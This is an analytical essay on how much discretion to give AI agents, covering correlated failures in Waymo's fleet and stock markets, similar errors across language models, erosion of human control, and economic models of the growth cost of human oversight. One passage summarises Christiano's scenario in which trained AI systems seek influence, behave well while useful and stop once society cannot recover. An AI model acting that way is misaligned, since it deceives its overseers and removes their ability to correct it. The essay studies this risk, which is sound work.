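### Which tasks need wide discretion

Approving each step takes the most time in jobs that consist of many small steps. The port of Bun involved 6,502 commits (recorded sets of changes). If Sumner had spent two minutes approving each one, he would have needed about 217 hours, or 27 eight-hour days, for a project that took 11 days in all. Finding the cause of a fault or watching a training run overnight is similar. An agent needs wide discretion over the steps in such work, but not over the aim or whether anyone uses the result. Owners can reasonably grant that discretion if the agent works on a copy they can restore, and if they can check whether it succeeded without relying on the agent's own account.

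Much other work ends in one decision that matters. An agent can collect a patient's records, compare the treatments and draft a prescription, and a doctor can then decide in a few minutes. Leaving that decision to the doctor gives up little of the time saved, unless there are so many decisions that the minutes add up, as they would with renewals of common drugs. The review is worth those minutes only if the doctor knows something the agent doesn't or can check its sources. For routine cases, Utah's approach of checking every case at first and only a sample later makes better use of a doctor's time.

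Choosing what to work on needs even fewer approvals. Very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote was high-level planning, and the company's researchers believed they were still better than AI at picking promising ideas. People can therefore keep making these decisions for now without losing much, although one researcher was not at all confident that the advantage would last.

In a few jobs a person can't act in time. An automatic brake or a program that blocks a cyberattack may have less than a second. People have to test these systems thoroughly and decide beforehand when they may act, because the Volvo drivers show how little use a human backup can be. Shooting down an incoming missile is another such job. Bombing a building can usually wait an hour, and the commanders who set the pace of strikes can allow that time for checking what is inside.

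## How the stakes grow as more decisions are delegated

A system can become safer with every update and still do more harm each year, because people use it for more things. A simple way to estimate the harm is

expected loss = number of decisions × chance of error × loss per error.

If the manufacturer's software makes 1,000 payments a month, gets one in 100 wrong and loses $500 on each error, the expected loss is $5,000 a month. Suppose the software then becomes ten times more accurate, and the company lets it make 100,000 payments a month, including bigger ones that raise the average loss per error to $2,000. The expected loss rises to $200,000 a month, 40 times what it was. This may still be a good deal, since the staff who used to make those payments made mistakes too.

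The formula covers how stakes rise as decisions become more numerous or larger. It leaves out that stakes also rise when systems share a flaw and can fail together, when errors become harder to reverse, and when people come to depend on a system so much that switching it off would do too much harm.

### Failing one at a time or all at once

Suppose a million systems each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one system fails each day. If they all have a single cause, nothing fails for a very long time, and then every system fails on the same day. Engineers call this a correlated failure.

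| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that a given day has no failures | 37% | 99.9999% |
| How often at least 10 fail on one day | Once in about 25,000 years | Once in about 2,700 years |
| Failures on such a day | Usually 10 or 11 | 1,000,000 |

The formula gives the same expected loss in both cases only if each failure costs the same no matter how many happen at once, which is rarely true. When one system fails, a technician fixes it and other systems take over its work. When all of them fail, there are no spares and too few technicians. If each failure costs $1,000 on an ordinary day but $50,000 when every system is down, the average loss is $1,000 a day with independent failures and $50,000 a day with a shared cause.

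Shared failures are also harder to learn from. In ten years, engineers would see about 3,650 independent failures and could study each one. If the failures had a shared cause, the engineers would have a 99.6 percent chance of seeing none, so they could learn very little about the danger from a perfect ten-year record.

### Driverless cars

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, or about 180 instead of about 1,020. The company did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal regulators require, and it publishes the data. Its figure for human drivers includes an allowance for injury crashes not reported to the police, without which the reduction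 would be about 74 percent. For serious injuries, where Waymo makes no such allowance, the reduction is 95 percent.

The number of accidents can rise even while the accident rate falls. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, but accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company put more of them on the road. Whether this makes the city more dangerous depends on how much human driving the robotaxis replace. At Waymo's rates, injuries would increase only if the robotaxis drove more than five times as many miles as they took over from human drivers.

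Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where its cars have since shown a shared flaw. On April 19, 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones five times. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, Waymo listed 3,871 affected vehicles and estimated that all of them had the defect. Because the cars in such a fleet run much the same software, they can all share a flaw, whereas human drivers make different mistakes.

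Shared software can also be fixed faster than thousands of human drivers could be retrained. Waymo began updating the cars on June 16 and had updated every driverless one by June 29.

The repair didn't solve the problem. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, noting that these incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over the ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets, as Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

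On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* counts 11 incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 9, none of which caused a collision or an injury. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo had already fixed the fault in how its cars respond to police directing traffic but was still working on the one involving closed freeway lanes. Regulators are also investigating whether an update in late 2025 failed to stop the cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations came after it.

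None of this contradicts the finding that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do. But injury statistics don't include near misses, and an average over 271 million miles is a poor guide to rare events that involve many cars at once.

Human supervision can itself become a weakness that many machines share. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a spike. A backlog built up, the delays added to the congestion, and the company paused its service.

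A blackout can quickly overwhelm the workers who help self-driving cars. If each of 1,000 cars normally asks for help once every ten hours, 100 requests arrive per hour, and ten workers who take two minutes over each can handle 300. If a blackout makes every car ask twice an hour, 2,000 requests arrive and the queue grows by 1,700 an hour. Waymo responded to this weakness in its supervision by giving its cars more discretion, along with more information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

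Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the streets could mean moving particular cars first. That is hard for a company that handles each car separately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the prospect of hundreds of stalled cars blocking roads during an earthquake, flood or fire. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the streets of Wuhan because of what police called a "system failure", according to Reuters (2026).

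### Whether different models make different mistakes

Using several different systems should protect against shared flaws, but only if they really do make different mistakes. For averaging out errors, N systems are worth about as much as

N / [1 + (N − 1)·ρ]

independent ones. Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents running the same model made forecasts with errors that correlated at about 0.68. Ten such agents were therefore worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than one agent working alone. With large numbers, even a weak correlation matters. A million systems with errors that correlate at only 0.01 are worth about 100 independent ones.

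Buying models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. By the same formula, the three were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of this correlation would exist no matter how different the models were, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

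Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided that problem by using multiple-choice exams. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time on one set of tests. Random wrong answers would have matched a third of the time, though that baseline is somewhat low because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More worryingly, accurate models made more similar mistakes than less accurate ones, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, errors may become rarer but more alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers can overstate how diverse a group of models is.

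Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3 percent would get no interviews. When each firm used a language model chosen at random, about 20 percent got none. Some of them may have been weak candidates whom any sensible employer would reject. But an applicant whom the models underrate can't count on the next firm to judge them differently.

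*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines the common strategy of protecting against dangerous AI with several layers of defense. If each of three safeguards misses one attack in 100 and their failures are independent, one attack in a million gets through. If they all miss the same attacks, one in 100 gets through, the same as with a single safeguard.

### Two failures in the stock market

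Financial firms gave programs wide discretion long before language models existed, and the flash crash of May 6, 2010, showed how speed raises the stakes. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1,000 points, or 9 percent, and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. According to a joint report by US regulators, a fund company had set a program to sell $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, keeping its sales at 9 percent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Researchers still disagree about how much this one program contributed.

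The programs may all have followed their instructions. The expected-loss formula counts errors in individual decisions, so it can miss a failure caused by how the decisions interact. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the fall. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, so people could reverse part of the damage.

The trading firm Knight Capital could reverse much less. On August 1, 2012, it began using new software that a technician had failed to install on one of its eight servers. An obsolete program on that server began sending orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. People were watching, but they made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. Most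 of the trades stood. Knight needed a rescue from investors within days and merged with a rival the next year.

After the flash crash, regulators added circuit breakers, which are rules that stop trading automatically when prices move too far. The first version paused a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. Later rules set price bands for each stock and halted the whole market after falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent. Several exchanges also added "kill switches" to cut off a firm that trades beyond preset limits. The market-wide halts took effect four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time. But in August 2015, nearly 1,300 pauses in individual stocks and funds in one day made it harder for traders to value some of the funds.

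Circuit breakers give people overall control without local control, because people decide in advance when trading must stop but nobody reviews each trade. They suit stock markets because prices provide an instant warning and investors can usually wait 15 minutes. Hospital software may give no clear signal when it goes wrong, and patients may be unable to wait.

### When switching off becomes too expensive

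*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an "erosion of control", in which a series of sensible decisions could leave people unable to stop their machines. A firm first lets AI write emails and handle paperwork, then run projects, then manage departments and supply chains. Each step saves time or money, and a firm that refuses falls behind its competitors. As AI speeds up business, firms need more AI just to keep pace, and people lose the skills they would need to take over again. Eventually, people's livelihoods would depend on the systems so much that turning them off would be like shutting down the power grid.

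This overlaps with the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but the focus here is on the cost of stopping. For example, a hospital might suspect a fault in its scheduling software and expect the fault to do $100,000 of harm a day. In the first year, switching to paper costs $10,000 a day because the staff still remember how to use it, so the hospital turns the software off. Ten years later, nobody remembers, and switching would cost $1 million a day, so the hospital has good reason to keep running software that it believes is faulty. Its managers still have the formal authority to turn the software off, but a fault now has to do more than $1 million of harm a day to justify it, compared with $10,000 in the first year.

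Hendrycks and colleagues offer no data on how fast this is happening, and their account makes each step seem more inevitable than it is. California, for example, imposed its freeway ban within a week of the incidents, and Waymo extended the suspension to other states. But Waymo had offered freeway rides only since 2025, and its passengers could still take another car or a slower route. A ban would be much harder to impose in a city where most commuters had sold their cars.

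People can depend on a technology without losing control of it. Modern cities can't function for long without electricity, and they manage that risk with backup generators, spare capacity and regulation. These precautions cost money every year, including the many years when nothing goes wrong, so firms under competitive pressure are tempted to cut them.

### Christiano's scenario and Hanson's reply

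Christiano combined shared failure and dependence in *What failure looks like*, a 2019 post that describes two ways things could go badly, one slow and one more sudden. In the slow one, machines become very good at pursuing goals that people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, and human influence fades because what people really want is harder to measure.

Training selects AI systems that perform well. A system that wants influence will also perform well, because that is how it gains influence, so training could produce such systems without anyone noticing. At first they would make themselves useful. Some would occasionally fail badly, for example when an automated company stole its customers' money, and people would deal with each case. But society would keep delegating more work until it could no longer recover if many systems failed at once. At that point, the influence-seeking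 systems would no longer gain by behaving well.

Christiano expects the disaster to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would fail in response to the shock and make it worse. Other systems would then face conditions unlike any in their training and start to fail too. He calls this a correlated automation failure. He also warns that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may get no medium-sized warning before the large one.

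Christiano's scenario combines influence-seeking systems with cascading failure, and the evidence for the two differs. He said he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but cascading failure can happen without them. The flash crash and the San Francisco blackout both followed a similar pattern on a small scale, and neither involved machines that sought influence. Ordinary, brittle systems could therefore cause much of the damage he describes, although people would have a better chance of rebuilding afterward if no machines were working against them.

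The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano's fear doesn't fit what economists know about delegation. When a principal, such as an owner, can't see everything that an agent, such as a manager, knows and does, the agent can often keep some extra benefit at the principal's expense, called an agency rent. Hanson thinks it plausible that these losses grow roughly in proportion to the work delegated. A principal who delegates twice as much would then gain and lose about twice as much, and so would still benefit overall.

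Hanson adds that this research hasn't found smarter agents to be more troublesome, other things being equal. Most of its models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses they predict are usually modest. He asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers, and suspects the child would do better with more capable ones. Anyone who thinks AI is radically different should have to show why.

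In these models, the principal is usually perfectly rational too, and delegates only when it expects to gain. This rules out a catastrophic misjudgment from the start. For example, a company might expect new software to save it $1 million a year, and believe there is a 1 percent chance that the software will instead cause a $20 million loss. It then expects to gain 0.99 × $1 million − 0.01 × $20 million, or $790,000. If the true chance is 10 percent, it should expect to lose $1.1 million. The company would refuse the software if it knew this, but if it can't judge the risk, it will delegate and be worse off on average as a result.

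Very few models cover a principal who understands less than the agent, and most assume that courts will enforce contracts. Agency rents measure only what the principal loses on the delegated work, not what agents later do with the wealth or influence they have gained. Hanson's child ruler may also have little choice about how much to delegate. If the neighboring king gets brilliant advisers, the child may have to hand more decisions to advisers to keep up.

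Hanson is right that intelligence alone doesn't make an agent disloyal, and people routinely benefit from doctors and lawyers who know far more than they do. But those professionals answer to courts and licensing boards, and rivals can expose their mistakes. Hanson also lists conditions that make delegation harder, including hidden information and agents that can easily coordinate. Thousands of copies of one model might coordinate very easily. Existing research therefore can't settle whether Christiano is right, but it does identify conditions people could watch for.

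### Measuring the stakes

One sign of rising stakes would be a larger share of actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimates that share at 0.8 percent, but the estimate covers only one company's customers at one time. The number of irreversible actions matters too. If the share stayed at 0.8 percent while agents took a hundred times as many actions, they would take a hundred times as many irreversible ones.

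Another sign would be more organizations relying on the same few models. If three models had 50, 30 and 20 percent of the users in an industry, two users picked at random would share a model 38 percent of the time. An estimate of correlated failure would need to include both how similar different models' errors are and how many organizations depend on each model. Researchers have measured the similarity of errors, at least on exams and forecasts, but there appears to be no public count of how many hospitals, banks or power companies depend on each model.

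The most direct measure of dependence is the time people would need to restore manual operation, but nobody seems to publish it regularly. Waymo's recall filing shows that the company finished updating its cars six weeks after the incidents of May 18, but that is how long the repair took, not how long people would need to manage without the cars. An organization could use a drill to measure how quickly it can return to manual operation. A hospital, for example, could turn off its scheduling software on a quiet day each year and record how long the staff took to get appointments running normally. If the drill took two hours one year and two days a few years later, the hospital would know it had become more dependent on the software, even if the software had never failed.

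## How much growth human control would cost

Human review, spare capacity and drills take time and money, and across a whole economy they could mean slower growth. Few economists have tried to estimate how much slower. The most direct attempt, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the US research organization RAND, compares an imaginary economy that uses AI only as a tool with one that lets agents work on their own. The agent economy grew 3.8 percentage points faster per year on average. That is an enormous difference, but the comparison does not measure the effect of human control alone.

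### Tool World and Agent World

In both of Sytsma's worlds, output Y depends on physical capital K (such as buildings and machines), technology A and labor. In Tool World only people supply labor, L, and output is

Y = K^α·(A·L)^(1−α).

Here α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.35. In Agent World, N agents work alongside people, and each does as much as ω people, so output is

Y = K^α·[A·(L + ω·N)]^(1−α).

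Sytsma lets ω range from 1 to 10. If 100 people work with 50 agents that each do the work of four people, the effective workforce is 300 instead of 100, and output roughly doubles even before the economy adds machines and offices to match.

Technology improves through research, according to the equation

annual increase in A = λ·R·A^φ.

R is research effort, φ is about 0.45, and λ is a constant that makes productivity growth start at its recent rate of 0.9 percent a year. In Tool World, people do all the research, and tools make each researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive. In Agent World, agents also do research on their own, and each agent does the work of 1 to 20 human researchers.

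Because φ is below 1, technology improves more and more slowly in percentage terms unless research effort keeps growing. Once technology has doubled, the same researchers produce percentage growth that is 32 percent slower. (Sytsma's text says that a positive φ makes each further step harder to find, which would require a minus sign in front of φ. Growth would then be 63 percent slower.)

The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware society buys and on how many agents, χ, each unit can run. Society spends between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP on hardware, whose price falls 15 percent a year until it is 99 percent below its 2025 level. From a starting year between 2026 and 2030, χ also rises as hardware gets cheaper. Sytsma calls this feature self-replication, but the equation only assumes that the number of agents rises faster when computing is cheap, and doesn't describe agents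 building other agents. When the price has fallen by 90 percent, a dollar buys ten times as much hardware. At the strongest setting, each unit also runs ten times as many agents, so the dollar pays for 100 times as many agents as in 2025. At the weakest setting, it pays for about 13 times as many.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma simulated the years 2025 to 2045 a thousand times, with a different random combination of values each time.

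| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean output in 2045, relative to Tool World |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.97 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

The mean gap between the two worlds was 3.8 points a year, and the median was 2.6. The world with tools grew faster in about 2 percent of the runs, by only about 0.1 points, when agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

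A few extreme runs, in which Agent World ended up orders of magnitude richer, raise the average output ratio to about 3.6. The median gap in annual growth, 2.6 percentage points, is a better guide to the typical run. Over 20 years it compounds into an economy about 1.65 times as large, which is still a very large difference.

The gap depended most on χ, the number of agents a given amount of hardware can run, then on hardware spending and how productive agents are in research. Sytsma's range for χ runs from one agent per 100,000 units of hardware to one per 100, and the report classes it as highly speculative, with no direct evidence. The main influence on the gap therefore has little to do with how closely people supervise the agents.

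Sytsma also found that the gains came mostly in runs where agents made up at least 90 percent of the research workforce. When they made up less than 25 percent, Agent World grew only slightly faster than Tool World. Above 90 percent, it grew more than 30 percentage points a year faster in 2045, according to the results section, though the lead is given as 25 points or more in the report's summary and more than 15 in its introduction. Sytsma attributes this pattern to discoveries getting harder as knowledge accumulates. In the runs with the most agents, productivity growth fell to a low around 2040 and recovered after 2042, once there were enough agents to outweigh the growing difficulty.

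Simple arithmetic explains part of the pattern. Suppose there are 100 human researchers.

| Agents' share of researchers | Number of agents | Total researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 111 |
| 50% | 100 | 200 |
| 90% | 900 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Raising the agents' share of the research workforce from 10 to 50 percent less than doubles that workforce, while raising it from 50 to 90 percent multiplies the workforce by five. No one in the model chooses the agents' share. It is high in runs where hardware can support huge numbers of agents, and those agents also enlarge the workforce in the rest of the economy. The simulations don't show that a country would lose most of the benefits by reserving a tenth of its research jobs for people, though Sytsma suggests that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits.

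Sytsma then estimated that the safety of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the GDP of 2025 to make up for the lost output. The figure depends on risk aversion, which is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The most risk-averse planner needs the least compensation, because that planner places the least value on the extra output in the richest runs.

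These amounts look small next to an economy 3.6 times as large, partly because agents take years to build up their lead and partly because Sytsma discounts future output by 8 percent a year, so a dollar of output in 2045 counts as only 21 cents today. If the growth gap continued after 2045, the safety benefits would have to be worth 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP. Sytsma considers the original range a fairly low bar if restricting AI to tools would prevent a catastrophe.

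Getting self-replicating agents a year earlier was worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP in the median run, or about 5 percent for each month. The middle 90 percent of runs ranged from 20 to 380 percent. These figures include growth unrelated to agents, because the calculation moves the economy's whole growth path forward by a year. By the same method, an economy without AI that grew at 1.8 percent would gain about 18 percent of a year's GDP, so nearly a third of the 60 percent comes from ordinary growth.

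### What the gap measures

The 3.8-point gap between Agent World and Tool World mostly measures the value of adding a vast new workforce. Agents in the model can fully replace workers, and their numbers can grow far faster than the human population. A law requiring people to approve agents' decisions would not turn Agent World into Tool World, because a firm with 1,000 agents and ten people who approve their biggest decisions would still have nearly all of the extra labor. Human approval would lower growth by the full 3.8 points only if it made the new workforce useless.

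Sytsma's assumptions also lower growth in Tool World. Its labor force grows only as fast as the population, by 0.5 to 0.7 percent a year. Tools help researchers, but a bookkeeper or a nurse who uses AI benefits only when research improves technology in general. Within each run, tools also help researchers by the same amount in 2045 as in 2025. OpenAI's researchers fit neither world, because they set the priorities for agents that do far more work than they do. Their example suggests that people can get much more from AI than Tool World allows without giving up the main decisions.

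The assumptions about Agent World are generous. Its agents do what people want, and workers who lose their jobs cause no political backlash. The model has no explicit limit on electricity, although some runs contain thousands of times more agents than human workers. It also treats agents as perfect substitutes for people, so no job needs a human. Sytsma acknowledges that growth would probably be much lower if work required both people and agents, because the size of the human workforce would then limit it.

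Sytsma presents the two worlds as extremes, not forecasts. They can show how strong the incentive to build autonomous agents could be, but not how much a particular rule about human approval would reduce growth, because the model includes no such rule.

### Higher and lower forecasts

Human control can't reduce growth by more than AI could add, and economists disagree widely about how much that is. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) collects forecasts of the extra annual growth from AI over the next decade, which range from 0.1 to 30 percent. It traces the range to disagreements about which tasks AI can do, how quickly institutions will let it do them, and whether it can automate research.

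*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives an estimate near the top of the range, with about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth (more than 30 percent a year) this century. Its main argument is that as an economy grew richer, it could build more AI workers, who would produce more output and research, which would fund still more AI workers. By their estimate, this loop speeds up if doubling the stock of machines and AI workers raises output by at least 60 percent, even before counting the benefit of new ideas.

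They also show that growth could become explosive without any research. In their simplest model, this happens if hardware that does one person's work costs no more than

$150,000·s^(10/7),

where s is the share of income that the economy saves. They estimate from the computing power of the human brain that the hardware would cost about $15,000. The economy would then have to save about 20 percent of its income, which is within the historical range for Western countries. But if matching the brain takes ten times as much computing as they assume, the economy would have to save everything it earned. They expect falling hardware prices to ease this problem, and they don't strongly endorse the calculation, which also leaves out the cost of robots.

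Acemoglu, who prefers AI that advises people, is at the other extreme. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates the gain by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI did 5 percent of an economy's tasks and made them 14 percent cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.7 percent. Acemoglu expects AI to be able to do only about 5 percent of tasks profitably within ten years, according to MIT Sloan, and to raise GDP by only about 1 percent over the decade. If he is right, people could keep every decision and lose very little growth.

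His estimate relies on early studies of AI's effects. Given how much OpenAI's agents can now do, 5 percent may be too low. But an agent that can do a task may not do it profitably in an ordinary firm. In May 2026 Shenk judged that the skeptics were ahead so far, because fewer than 10 percent of firms in most US sectors had adopted AI and scientific productivity had not picked up. Such figures change slowly, and they are weak evidence of what will happen once agents can do most office work.

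A third group of economists expects AI to become very capable but raise growth only gradually. In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made a bottleneck argument much like Growiec's. As machines make other goods cheap, the tasks that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending. Explosive growth is still possible in their model if AI fully automates both production and research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI research, where the tasks left to people would take up a growing share of the cost and eventually limit how fast the research advances.

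Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people today have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how much these "weak links" limit growth. In its model, if machines became infinitely productive at all the thinking work that now earns a third of US GDP, output would rise by less than a fifth. In one simulation, machines everywhere keep improving relative to people as fast as they have across American business, and growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. In another, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always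 need people.

The draft is preliminary, and the two economists asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks had been automated in each decade, a step they call heroic. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model with bottlenecks, by Davidson and others, in which growth can still explode if automation spreads quickly enough.

Most economists expect much slower growth than in Sytsma's Agent World. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. Their median forecast for US growth in 2050 was 2.5 percent. When asked to assume that by 2030 AI could run a business as well as a highly competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all household and industrial tasks, they raised it only to 3.5 percent, with an 80 percent range from 1 to 7 percent. AI experts in the same survey expected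 5.3 percent, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Sytsma's average of 5.8 percent is above both figures but within the economists' range.

### The price of approving only some decisions

Few people propose banning agents from all work. A more realistic rule would let agents do most work but require a person to approve high-stakes decisions, such as launching a drug or closing a power station. There appears to be no published estimate of how such a rule would affect a country's growth.

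Growth models can give a rough idea of how much human control would slow growth. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if people must hold key decision-making roles, those roles count as tasks that AI can't automate, even if AI could do them well. The effect on growth then depends on how much of the economy's work is kept for people, and how well machine work can make up for a shortage of human work. Economists usually measure how well machines can do this by the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ε), rather than Growiec's ε. Both are lower when machines make up for less of the shortage.

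Suppose machines do 5.8 percent more work each year for 20 years, matching the growth of output in the average run of Agent World, while people do the same amount of work throughout. Growiec's bottleneck formula then gives the following growth rates for the whole economy.

| Share of work that people keep at the start | Annual growth if σ = 0.5 | Annual growth if σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 5.8% |
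| 1% | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| 25% | 3.6% | 2.6% |

If people keep 1 percent of the work, growth is 0.1 to 0.3 points a year lower, a small part of Sytsma's 3.8-point gap. If they keep a quarter, it is 2.2 to 3.2 points lower, most of the gap. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show that the loss of growth depends heavily on whether people approve a few decisions or many.

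The loss of output also grows over time. If σ is 0.3 and people keep 1 percent of the work, output can never exceed about seven times its starting level, however productive the machines become. That limit assumes the amount of human labor in those tasks stays fixed. If all the workers whom machines replaced moved into the remaining human jobs, the limit would rise to about 720 times the starting level, according to Erdil and Besiroglu's formula. But approving drug launches takes expertise, and few displaced drivers or clerks could do it right away.

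Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which machines eventually do everything with one in which people always do 3 percent of tasks. In their model, people keep those tasks because machines can't do them, but a rule reserving the tasks for people would have the same effect. If machines improve at the pace typical of American business, the two futures are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. If machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, the same 3 percent prevents growth from exploding before 2060. Human control could therefore reduce growth much more in an economy where machines improve quickly.

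None of these models includes the time that work spends waiting for approval. If an official takes five minutes to approve a new medicine but the file waits three months to be read, the economy loses three months of the medicine's benefits. Hiring more staff would shorten the queue and might cost far less than the delay.

The share of work that people keep also depends on what approving a decision involves. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws lessons from policing, distinguishes narrow tools from general-purpose AI. An officer can judge a narrow tool's output using information the tool lacks, without checking how it reached its answer. But if general-purpose AI does the analysis, meaningful oversight takes the same time and expertise the AI was supposed to save. For example, a detective who must read 2,000 documents to check an AI's summary saves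 almost no time, while one who only has to check the three documents behind a proposed arrest can finish in an hour.

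## How much risk faster growth could justify

Economists can estimate the value of human control by asking how much risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. Growiec and Prettner compare two futures. In the first, people keep the high-level decisions and the economy grows at 1.75 percent a year, close to its historical rate. In the second, AI takes over those decisions permanently and growth rises to between 5 and 40 percent a year, but the AI's goals may conflict with human survival, in which case everyone dies. They calculate the chance of extinction at which a planner acting for humanity would find the two futures equally good.

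How much risk is justified depends heavily on the planner's preferences, including risk aversion, θ, and the discount rate, ρ. If one person consumes twice as much as another, an extra dollar is worth half as much to the richer person when θ is 1, and a quarter as much when θ is 2. A planner with a high θ therefore sees little reason to risk what people already have to make them richer. The discount rate measures how much less future welfare counts than present welfare. At 3 percent a year, welfare 23 years from now counts half as much as welfare today.

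### A worked example

The mathematics is simplest when θ is 1, because each year's welfare is then the natural logarithm of consumption, ln C. Adding up all future years, with discounting, gives the human-run future a value of

ln C₀/ρ + g/ρ²,

where C₀ is present consumption and g is the growth rate. The AI-run future has the same formula with its own growth rate, g_AI. If the AI kills everyone at once with probability p, and death counts as zero, the gamble is worth (1 − p) times the value of the AI-run future. The two options are equally good when

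p = (g_AI − g) / (ρ·ln C₀ + g_AI).

In Growiec and Prettner's table, a planner with a discount rate of 3 percent would accept up to a 45 percent risk of extinction if AI raised growth to 30 percent. If AI raised growth only to 5 percent, the largest acceptable risk would be about 9 percent.

C₀ is consumption as a multiple of the level at which life would be no better than death. Growiec and Prettner use today's consumption without stating the number, but a result of 45 percent implies a C₀ of about 47,000. An American consumes roughly $47,000 a year, so the break-even level would be $1 a year. If it were $470, C₀ would be 100 and the acceptable risk would rise to 64 percent.

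### Why a little more risk aversion changes the answer

When θ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling of 1/(θ − 1), however rich people become. At θ = 1.5 the ceiling is 2, and a C₀ of 47,000 already gives 1.99. Even infinite wealth would raise welfare by only about half a percent. The planner would be risking everything for that small gain, so the acceptable risk falls to 0.28 percent. (One passage in the paper gives 0.0028 percent, but the table and the discussion of the results give 0.28.) At θ = 2 people are even closer to the ceiling, and the acceptable risk is about 0.001 percent.

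Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ above 1 because most estimates of individual risk aversion are in that range. They conclude that the planner would probably avoid AI this powerful unless it was almost completely safe. But that conclusion also depends on the scale of C₀, which matters much more when θ is above 1.

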